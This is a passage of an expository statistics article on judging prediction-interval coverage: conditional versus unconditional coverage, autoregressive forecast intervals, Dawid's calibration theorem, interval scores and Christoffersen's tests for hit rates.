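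Their recommended version of the ERT estimates the average absolute gap between coverage at x and the nominal level. The classifier only needs to predict whether coverage at each x is above or below nominal. For a 95% interval, a case predicted to be above scores 0.05 for a hit and −0.95 for a miss, and a case predicted to be below scores −0.05 for a hit and 0.95 for a miss. The ERT is the average score. In the battery example, a classifier given the production line would put the new line above nominal and the old line below. Both lines would average 0.05, which is the true gap. With 1,500 test batteries, the standard error would be about 0.005.

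A classifier that misjudges some cases gets a lower average score, so the ERT tends to understate the problem. A value near zero may mean that coverage is even or that the classifier missed the pattern.

Braun and colleagues tested the measures on simulated data with eight predictors, only one of which affected the size of the errors. They compared a 90% conformal interval of constant width with ideal intervals that had exactly 90% coverage at every x, using 1,500 test cases.

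| Measure | Constant-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average gap | 0.098 | 0 |
| ERT, absolute gap | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Average gap across clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Coverage in the worst slice | 74% | 79% |

The cluster measure was almost the same for both methods, and the worst-slice measure falsely suggested a serious failure. On eight real data sets, clustering found on average about 34% of the largest gap that any classifier found. LightGBM, a fast decision-tree method that Braun and colleagues recommend as the default, found 69%.

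The ERT treats the interval rule as fixed, so it measures coverage given both the data and x. A rule with 92% coverage at every x would have an ERT of about 0.03 at a nominal 95%, even though its coverage does not vary with x. Braun and colleagues also split the ERT into overcoverage and undercoverage, which helps distinguish this rule from the battery example. The rule would show only undercoverage, while the battery example would show equal amounts of both.

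### Coverage given the latest observations

In a time series, the most recent values are like predictors, since the forecaster knows them and the next value depends on them. Take the series

Y(t+1) = φY(t) + ε,

where φ is a coefficient between −1 and 1 and ε is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose φ = 0.5 and, for simplicity, that the forecaster knows σ.

One 95% interval, 0 ± 2.26σ, ignores the last value and uses the long-run distribution of the series, which has a standard deviation of 1.155σ. It contains 95% of values over time. The plug-in interval is φ̂Y(n) ± 1.96σ, where Y(n) is the last value and φ̂ is the estimate of φ. Its centre is wrong by (φ̂ − φ)Y(n), so the same error in φ̂ reduces coverage more when the last value is extreme.

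The variance of φ̂ is about (1 − φ²)/n. If the last value is k long-run standard deviations from the mean, the variance of the error in the centre is about k²σ²/n, whatever the value of φ. Treating φ̂ as independent of the last value, the plug-in interval's coverage is therefore about

2Φ(1.96/√(1 + k²/n)) − 1.

| Distance of the last value from the mean, in long-run standard deviations | Interval that ignores the last value | Plug-in interval, 50 observations | Plug-in interval, 500 observations |
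|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 92.9% | 94.8% |

The interval that ignores the last value has the same defect as the single half-width for two production lines. *Imputation of Counterfactual Outcomes when the Errors are Predictable* (2024) shows that intervals of this kind can have correct unconditional coverage but wrong coverage given the last error, even in very large samples. The interval's misses also tend to come in runs, because an extreme value is often followed by another.

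The plug-in interval's shortfall is much smaller and shrinks like 1/n. Calibrating for average coverage barely helps after an extreme value. When the last value is three standard deviations from the mean, calibration would widen the half-width from 1.96σ to about 1.98σ and raise coverage from 92.9% to only 93.2%, while 95% coverage requires about 2.13σ. *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* describes a correction that depends on the last value and can be found by simulation. The correction reduces the error in coverage given the last value from order 1/n to order n^(−3/2).

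These figures all average over possible values of φ̂. The coverage of a single interval can be further from the nominal level. If the last value is three standard deviations from the mean, C(D) is 92.9% when φ̂ is one standard error from φ and 86.4% when it is two standard errors away.

#### The estimate also depends on the last value

The formula above treats φ̂ and the last value as independent, but the forecaster computes φ̂ from a series that includes the last value. Beutner, Heinemann and Smeekes (2017), in *A Justification of Conditional Confidence Intervals*, point out that the usual calculation treats the same observation as fixed when making the forecast and as random when allowing for estimation error. Researchers often justify this by assuming they have two independent series, one for estimating the parameters and one to forecast from, but they almost never do.

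Beutner and colleagues offer a more realistic justification. They estimate the parameters from the early part of the series and forecast from the last part, leaving a gap between the two. In many models, the influence of the past fades, so the two parts become nearly independent as the series grows. Beutner and colleagues prove that the resulting intervals agree with the standard ones in large samples.

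With 50 observations, the dependence between φ̂ and the last value can still matter. *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* gives the bias of the least-squares estimate as approximately φ(k² − 3)/n when the last value is k standard deviations from the mean. At three standard deviations, the bias is 0.06, about half the standard error of φ̂. This bias lowers the two-sided interval's coverage only from 92.9% to about 92.4%, because coverage lost at one end is mostly regained at the other.

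One-sided bounds lack this protection. If the last value is three standard deviations above the mean, the independence formula gives 93.5% coverage for both the upper and the lower 95% plug-in bounds. Including the bias changes the coverage to about 95.6% for the upper bound and about 90.7% for the lower bound. These figures are rough because the bias formula is itself a large-sample approximation.

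### What the simulation holds fixed

To estimate coverage given the predictors, the simulation fixes x and the true parameters. Each replication redraws the whole data set, computes the interval at x, and scores it using the true distribution of Y at x. Scoring the same data sets at many values of x gives a grid with a row for each data set and a column for each x. Column averages estimate coverage given the predictors. Row averages, weighted by how common each x is, estimate C(D), and the weighted average of the whole grid estimates unconditional coverage.

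The designer of a regression simulation also has to choose whether to redraw the predictors in the training data or keep them fixed and redraw only the outcomes. Wang and Politis distinguish several such ways of conditioning and show that they agree in large samples.

For a time series, the simulation has to fix the last value and redraw everything before it. Simulating forwards and keeping only the series that end in the right place is wasteful. Only about one series in 1,100 would end within 0.1 standard deviations of a value three standard deviations above the mean. With normal errors, the series has the same distribution backwards as forwards, so the simulation can start at the end:

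1. Set Y(n) to the chosen value.
2. Draw Y(n−1) = φY(n) + η, where η is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and continue back to Y(1).
3. Estimate φ from the simulated series and compute the interval.
4. Find the probability that a normal variable with mean φY(n) and standard deviation σ falls inside it, using the true φ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and average the results.

This keeps the dependence between φ̂ and the last value. If the next value depends on the last p values, the simulation has to fix all of them. If the errors aren't normal, the series generally behaves differently in reverse, so this simple method no longer works.

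For real data, Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, use a "forward bootstrap". It generates a new series from the fitted model, refits the model to that series, and then forecasts from the real last values. This allows for estimation error but ignores the effect of the real last values on the estimates, because the new series doesn't have to end at those values. Bootstrap intervals can still have low coverage in small samples. In simulations with 25 observations and exponential errors, *The Splice Bootstrap* (2013) found that two bootstrap intervals had less than their nominal 90% coverage given the last value, though their coverage approached 90% in longer series.

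The table lists what each kind of coverage fixes and what it averages over. Every kind also fixes the method, the sample size and the true parameters.

| Kind of coverage | What it fixes | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional coverage | Nothing further | Data sets, the new case's predictors and its outcome |
| Conditional coverage, C(D) | All the observed data | The new case's predictors, if any, and its outcome |
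| Coverage given the predictors | The new case's x | Data sets and the outcome at x |
| Coverage given the data and the predictors | All the observed data and the new case's x | The outcome at x |
| Coverage given the last values of a series | The last value, or the last p values | The earlier part of the series and the next value |

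## Why calibration is judged by long-run frequency

These kinds of coverage are all probabilities, but each forecast has only one outcome, which falls either inside or outside its interval. One outcome is weak evidence about coverage. If the battery engineer tests one more battery and it falls inside the interval, that result is only about 1.2 times as likely under 95% coverage as under 80%. The engineer also cannot calculate C(D), because it depends on the unknown θ. However, anyone with a record of many forecasts can check the hit rate, which is the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals.

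### What a hit rate estimates

Each forecast scores 1 if the outcome falls inside its interval and 0 if it falls outside. Given everything that happened before forecast i, its expected score is the conditional coverage C(D_i). The difference between the score and C(D_i) therefore has mean zero whatever happened earlier, and its average over N forecasts approaches zero as N grows. So the hit rate approaches the average conditional coverage of the intervals in the record. When coverage is near 95%, the standard error of the hit rate is about 0.218/√N, which is 2.2 percentage points for 100 forecasts and 0.7 for 1,000.

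The average conditional coverage depends on how the forecaster produced the intervals.

| How the record arises | What the hit rate approaches |
|---|---|
| One interval, used for many new cases | That interval's conditional coverage, C(D) |
| A fresh data set for each forecast, with the same θ | The method's unconditional coverage at θ |
| A fresh data set for each forecast, with θ changing between problems | The average of the unconditional coverages at those values of θ |
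| Forecasts from a stable process, refitted each time to the latest n observations | The method's unconditional coverage at sample size n |
| Forecasts refitted each time to all the data so far | An average of the unconditional coverages at each sample size |

A low hit rate from one interval is a reason to replace that interval, but it isn't evidence against the method, which may still have exact unconditional coverage.

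Many records contain several intervals, each used for many outcomes. If the engineer measures 100 batteries every month and uses the resulting interval for the next 1,000, each month's hit rate depends mostly on that month's interval. Its standard deviation is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if the hits were independent. Over 12 months, the hit rate tends to be closer to 95%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Treating the 12,000 outcomes as independent would give 0.2.

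If the forecaster instead recomputes the exact 95% interval from all the data after every outcome, and the observations are independent and normal, each interval has a 95% chance of containing the next outcome and the hits are independent. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman proved this for the classical regression intervals in *On-line predictive linear regression*. This is surprising because successive intervals use almost the same data and their conditional coverages are nearly equal. But an interval that is too narrow tends to produce misses, and those outcomes enter the data and widen later intervals.

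With plug-in intervals, the same record would average over different shortfalls in coverage. For 100 forecasts starting with 10 observations, the expected hit rate is about 94%. Most of the shortfall comes from the early forecasts, so the hit rate would understate the method's coverage with 100 observations.

### Being right at the stated rate

The usual textbook justification for coverage is based on a hypothetical in which we repeatedly draw new data from one population with a fixed θ. Nobody does this in practice. Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, argue that the relevant repetition is using a method on a series of different real problems. Their principle is that, over repeated practical use, a method's average actual accuracy should be no lower than its average reported accuracy. They credit the idea to Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory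 of confidence intervals and, they say, repeatedly made this point.

The two kinds of repetition give the same answer if coverage is 95% at every θ, but they can differ if coverage varies with θ. Bayarri and Berger's example is a 95% confidence interval for a success probability, computed from 50 trials. Its coverage is 100% when the true probability is 0 or 1 and falls to 88.4% when it is 0.049. Under a strict reading of the textbook definition, this is an 88.4% interval. But the true probability is unlikely to be 0.049 in every one of a long series of real problems. When Bayarri and Berger average the coverage over nearby values of the true probability, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, the result is always close to 95%.

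The principle applies to Bayesian methods too. If a Bayesian reports 90% intervals throughout their career and only 70% of them contain the truth, something has gone badly wrong, even if they reasoned carefully about each problem.

Cai, Tian and colleagues (2006) extend the argument to predictors in *Predicting Future Responses Based on Possibly Misspecified Working Models*. They say that requiring nominal coverage at each fixed x is stringent and may not matter in practice, because the forecaster will use the method for people with many different characteristics. They therefore aim for nominal coverage on average over a population of interest.

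One advantage of requiring coverage only on average is shorter intervals. Cai and colleagues predicted survival after liver surgery from four measurements taken before the operation, using the records of 54 patients. Intervals designed to have 80% coverage for each patient averaged 43 days in length, and those with 80% coverage on average were 38 days long.

The other advantage of average coverage, that it is easy to correct, matters more when the model is wrong. Coverage for a particular patient may then be far from 80%, and with continuous predictors it is very hard to correct, because hardly any past patients share the same measurements. To correct the average, the forecaster adjusts one cutoff until 80% of the observed outcomes fall inside their intervals, preferably using cases left out of the fit. Cai and colleagues prove that the true average coverage of the adjusted rule converges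 to 80% even if the model is wrong. In large samples, the standard deviation of that coverage is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), which would be about 5 points for 54 patients.

An interval with the right average coverage can be too short for an individual patient. For one patient, the 80% interval ran from 328 to 424 days, while the version with the right average coverage ran from 346 to 403. Under the fitted model, the shorter interval must have less than 80% coverage for that patient. The right average coverage suits a hospital that will use the rule for everyone, but the patient would presumably prefer the longer interval.

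### Dawid's account of calibration

Repeated trials under identical conditions are rare in forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, describes a standard that requires neither such trials nor a "true" probability for each day. Meteorologists had experimented with forecasts such as a 75% probability that the day's maximum temperature in Denver would be between 63°F and 67°F. A forecaster who makes such statements is well calibrated if, in the long run, 75% of the 75% intervals contain the actual temperature.

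Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must expect to be well calibrated. Each day the forecaster learns the outcome and then makes the next forecast. Someone selects days to test, using any rule that relies only on information available the day before. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, the share of hits on those days is certain to approach the average stated probability. This follows from the same cancellation as before, with the forecaster's stated probability in place of C(D_i).

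Calibration is a demanding standard because a critic can choose which days to check. A forecaster's 75% intervals should contain 75% of outcomes across all days, and also across just the days after a miss or just the days after rain. The critic can't use the outcome itself to choose the days, because then they could select only the misses.

Dawid saw the theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose that on 80 of 100 days the temperature is above the median that the forecaster gave the day before. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of at least 80 such days is about 6 in 10 billion. A sensible person would conclude that the forecasts were too low and adjust the next one. A coherent forecaster can't do this, because each forecast already takes account of all the earlier outcomes. Real forecasters are rarely perfectly calibrated, and Dawid says that no realistic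 forecaster would be very confident of being so.

Dawid's theorem implies that forecasters must believe their own forecasts will be well calibrated, but only the actual hit rate shows whether they are right. Dawid also gives a condition for success: the truth must be one of the possibilities in the forecaster's model, and the data must eventually identify it. The forecasts will then almost certainly be well calibrated, so persistent miscalibration discredits the whole model.

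The daily feedback is essential. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the case where forecasters don't learn the outcomes as they go. If a coherent forecaster in that case regards the events as interchangeable, they expect to be well calibrated only if the events are also independent. The engineer who sets one interval for the next 1,000 batteries gets no feedback either. All 1,000 outcomes share the same errors in x̄ and s, so they aren't independent given what the engineer knows, and the hit rate approaches C(D) rather than 95%.

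### Two objections

In *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, Zhang and Politis objected to unconditional coverage because the forecaster has already seen the data.

They are right about what the forecaster wants to know, but their objection doesn't provide a way to check it. If each forecast uses fresh data, each C(D_i) produces only one hit or miss, so no record can separate one interval's coverage from the others'. Their own solution also relies on a long-run frequency, though a more informative one, because a guarantee level is a share of repeated data sets.

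The objection is strongest when the data show that an interval is unusually good or bad. Bayarri and Berger give an artificial example with two observations, each equally likely to be θ + 1 or θ − 1. The statistician estimates θ as the midpoint if the observations differ and as the observed value minus 1 if they are the same. This estimate is correct 75% of the time overall, but it is certain to be correct when the observations differ and is correct only half the time when they are the same.

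Suppose a method is always right in one situation and right half the time in another, and the two situations are equally common. Reporting 75% in both satisfies the frequency principle but ignores which situation has occurred. Reporting 100% in the first and 50% in the second also satisfies it, because the average is still 75%. This second report is more accurate: if a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, its average squared distance from the score is 0.125, compared with 0.188 for a constant 75%. Anyone with a long enough record can check both reports by sorting the cases into the two groups.

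In *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, Rubin (2019) describes a statistician who lists the possible truths about the population, simulates many data sets from each and records how often the method's interval contains the right value. Rubin calls this frequency, for a given truth, the method's local calibration. He then asks for calibration among the simulated data sets that resemble the observed one.

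This can change the battery engineer's answer a great deal. Suppose 10 batteries give s = 0.7 volts, and experience with similar lines makes the engineer confident that σ is close to 1 volt. In simulated samples with σ = 1, the exact 95% interval contains the next battery's voltage only about 89% of the time when s is near 0.7, and 99.7% of the time when s is near 1.3. An engineer who follows Rubin would widen the interval after seeing the small s.

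However, the result depends on which true values are simulated and how much weight each gets. If the engineer knows nothing about σ and spreads the weight evenly over its logarithm, many of the simulated samples with s near 0.7 come from lines where σ is about 0.7. Coverage among all the samples with s near 0.7 is then 95%, and the ordinary interval needs no adjustment. Choosing the weights means choosing a Bayesian prior. The engineer also has to decide which data sets count as similar, and stricter definitions leave fewer of them.

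I think the best reply to Rubin is to accept the request where the engineer has real knowledge about θ, then check the result by frequency. If past samples with a small s produced too many misses, the engineer can see this in the records.

### Perfect hit rates from useless intervals

The earlier method that returns either the whole number line or an empty set will have a hit rate close to 95% in any long record. If it chooses between the two at random, it even passes Dawid's test of selecting days in advance. Barber and colleagues call such an interval meaningless because it contains no information about the data. Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative in less obvious ways, as with Dawid's example of a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the probability for every day.

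Forecasts therefore also need sharpness, which for intervals means narrowness. A natural rule is to require the nominal coverage first and then prefer the shortest intervals. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a paper on criteria for judging predictions, uses coverage only as a requirement because the set of all possible outcomes always meets it. The paper then compares the methods that qualify by expected length alone.

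Average length can be misleading too. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, where two doctors predict recovery times. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob tells a random three-quarters of patients "zero to five years" and the rest "zero years". Both are right for 60% of patients, and Bob's intervals are shorter on average, at 3.75 years against Alice's four. But Bob tells a quarter of patients that they will recover immediately, and a patient who asks him twice may get two different answers.

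Min and colleagues generalize this. With probability 1 − p, their method returns a single point, and otherwise it returns an interval with the higher nominal level (1 − α)/p, which restores the average coverage. They tested it on simulated data whose errors fell into two separate clumps. With a 90% nominal level and p = 0.96, the average length fell from 22.9 to 22.6, with coverage of about 91% both times. At an 80% nominal level, it fell from 21.9 to 21.3.

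The trick works there because the interval already spans the gap between the clumps, and a little extra length at each end captures many more outcomes. It doesn't work for normal errors, where the average half-width rises from 1.96σ to 2.12σ with a 95% level and p = 0.98. Min and colleagues suggest also reporting how much a method's interval varies between runs on the same case. This detects the trick, although methods that train models from random starting points will also show some variation.

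Another solution is to score each forecast for width and accuracy together. The interval score of an interval from L to U is its width, U − L, plus 2/α times the distance between the outcome and the nearest endpoint if the outcome falls outside. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit of distance outside adds as much to the score as 40 units of width.

Raising L slightly saves width but increases the expected penalty in proportion to the probability that Y is below L. The two effects balance when that probability is α/2. The expected score is therefore lowest when L and U are the true 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of Y, given whatever the forecaster knows. For a normal predictand, the average scores are:

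| Forecast | Unconditional coverage | Average interval score, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct interval, ±1.96σ | 95% | 4.68 |
| 30% too narrow | 83% | 5.86 |
| 30% too wide | 98.9% | 5.23 |
| Min and colleagues' trick with p = 0.98 | 95% | 5.30 |
| Whole number line 95% of the time | 95% | Infinite |

Bob's method can't beat the correct interval on this score for any distribution, because each of its random choices does at least as badly.

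An empty set can be useful if the forecaster means it as a refusal to predict. Cai and colleagues predicted whether 274 heart attack patients would die or develop heart failure within a year. At a 70% level, their method gave 53 patients an empty set and was right for 87% of the others. A hospital with limited resources might prefer this to a less reliable prediction for everyone, but the 70% level alone wouldn't show which one it was getting.

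### Christoffersen's tests

A record can also have the right hit rate but misses that come in runs. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, observed that most earlier work tested only the overall rate. Testing only that rate works poorly in financial markets, where calm and turbulent periods alternate. An interval of constant width will be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones, yet its overall hit rate may still be right. As the blog post *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation* (2018) explains, hits and misses from correct one-step-ahead 95% intervals should look like independent tosses of a coin that lands on "hit" 95% of the time.

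#### Testing the rate

The first test compares how probable the record is if the hit probability is 95% with how probable it is at the observed hit rate. For 90 hits in 100 forecasts, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

−2 · [90 · ln(0.95/0.90) + 10 · ln(0.05/0.10)] = −2 · (4.866 − 6.931) = 4.13.

If the intervals are correct and the record is long, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Since 4.13 is above that cutoff, the test narrowly rejects 95% coverage.

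Wallis (2001) recast the likelihood-ratio tests as Pearson chi-squared tests, which compare observed and expected counts. If 90 of 100 intervals with 95% nominal coverage contain the outcome, the Pearson statistic is (90 − 95)²/95 + (10 − 5)²/5 = 5.26, which exceeds the cutoff of 3.84 used for both tests. The two statistics differ because both tests are large-sample approximations. Wallis also considers exact small-sample distributions. With 100 forecasts, the likelihood-ratio test rejects if there are at most one or at least ten misses, which happens 6.5% of the time when the intervals are correct, rather than the intended 5%.

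The test often misses miscalibration in short records. If 95% intervals have a true hit probability of 90%, the test rejects them only about 55% of the time with 100 forecasts. A forecaster needs about 3,900 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a hit probability of 94% from 95%.

#### Testing for runs

Christoffersen's second test asks whether a miss is more likely after another miss. Suppose there are exactly 95 hits in 100 forecasts, but the five misses are consecutive and fall in the middle of the record. The rate test gives a statistic of zero, which is a perfect result. Counting what followed each forecast gives:

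| | Next forecast hits | Next forecast misses |
|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 93 | 1 |
| After a miss | 1 | 4 |

The miss rate is about 1% after a hit and 80% after a miss. The test compares the probability of the record under these two rates with its probability under a single rate of 5/99. The statistic is 23.5, far above the cutoff of 3.84. Christoffersen's combined test adds the two statistics and uses a cutoff of 5.99, so it also rejects these forecasts.

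In the previous section's series with φ = 0.5, the interval that ignores the last value produces runs of misses. It misses about 18% of the time after a miss and 4% of the time after a hit.

#### A different meaning of "conditional coverage"

Christoffersen says that forecasts have correct "conditional coverage" if the probability of a hit is 95% given the information available when the forecaster made each forecast. In practice, the tests use only the previous hits and misses, whereas C(D) depends on all the data and the true parameters. For intervals based on estimated parameters, C(D) is almost never exactly 95%, so nearly every real method would fail Christoffersen's definition if the information included all the data and a critic knew θ.

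His tests don't require this much. If the exact normal interval is refitted after each observation, its hits are independent and each has a 95% probability, so it fails the tests only by chance, even though C(D) is different every time. If one interval with 92% conditional coverage is kept instead, its misses are independent but too frequent, so the second test will pass it and the first will eventually reject it. The tests also can't detect every kind of dependence, such as a weekly pattern that could leave successive hits and misses almost unrelated.

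### Hit rates in practice

Dawid cites research by Murphy and Winkler showing that experienced weather forecasters were well calibrated on the whole. Forecasters get the daily feedback that his theorem assumes, and they make enough forecasts for errors to show up quickly.

Economic forecasters have much shorter records. Wallis applied his tests to inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and from the Bank of England's "fan charts", which show ranges of probable inflation that widen further into the future. He found that the Bank's forecasts for the current quarter were well calibrated, but its year-ahead forecasts were less so because the ranges widened too quickly. With only a few years of quarterly forecasts, the tests could detect only large errors. Year-ahead forecasts also overlap, so one shock can cause several misses in a row even if every forecast was reasonable.

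Forecasting competitions avoid the shortage of data by using many series. The M4 competition in 2018 covered 100,000 time series, mostly from business and economics, and invited entrants to submit 95% intervals as well as point forecasts. According to the organisers' results, the intervals of the two most accurate entries contained about 95% and 96% of the outcomes. Most of the other entries' intervals contained too few, and those of a simple benchmark that forecast no change contained only about 86%. The organisers ranked the intervals by a scaled version of the interval score, so entrants couldn't do well by submitting very wide intervals.

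In a competition like this, each series has its own data and its own θ, so the hit rate estimates a method's average coverage over the kinds of series included. With 100,000 series, this estimate has little random error, even though the outcomes within each series are related. But a 95% average could combine 99% coverage for stable series with 85% for volatile ones, and a company forecasting its own sales has only one series. The company could get a more relevant hit rate by scoring the method on similar series, but it would be less precise because there would be fewer of them.
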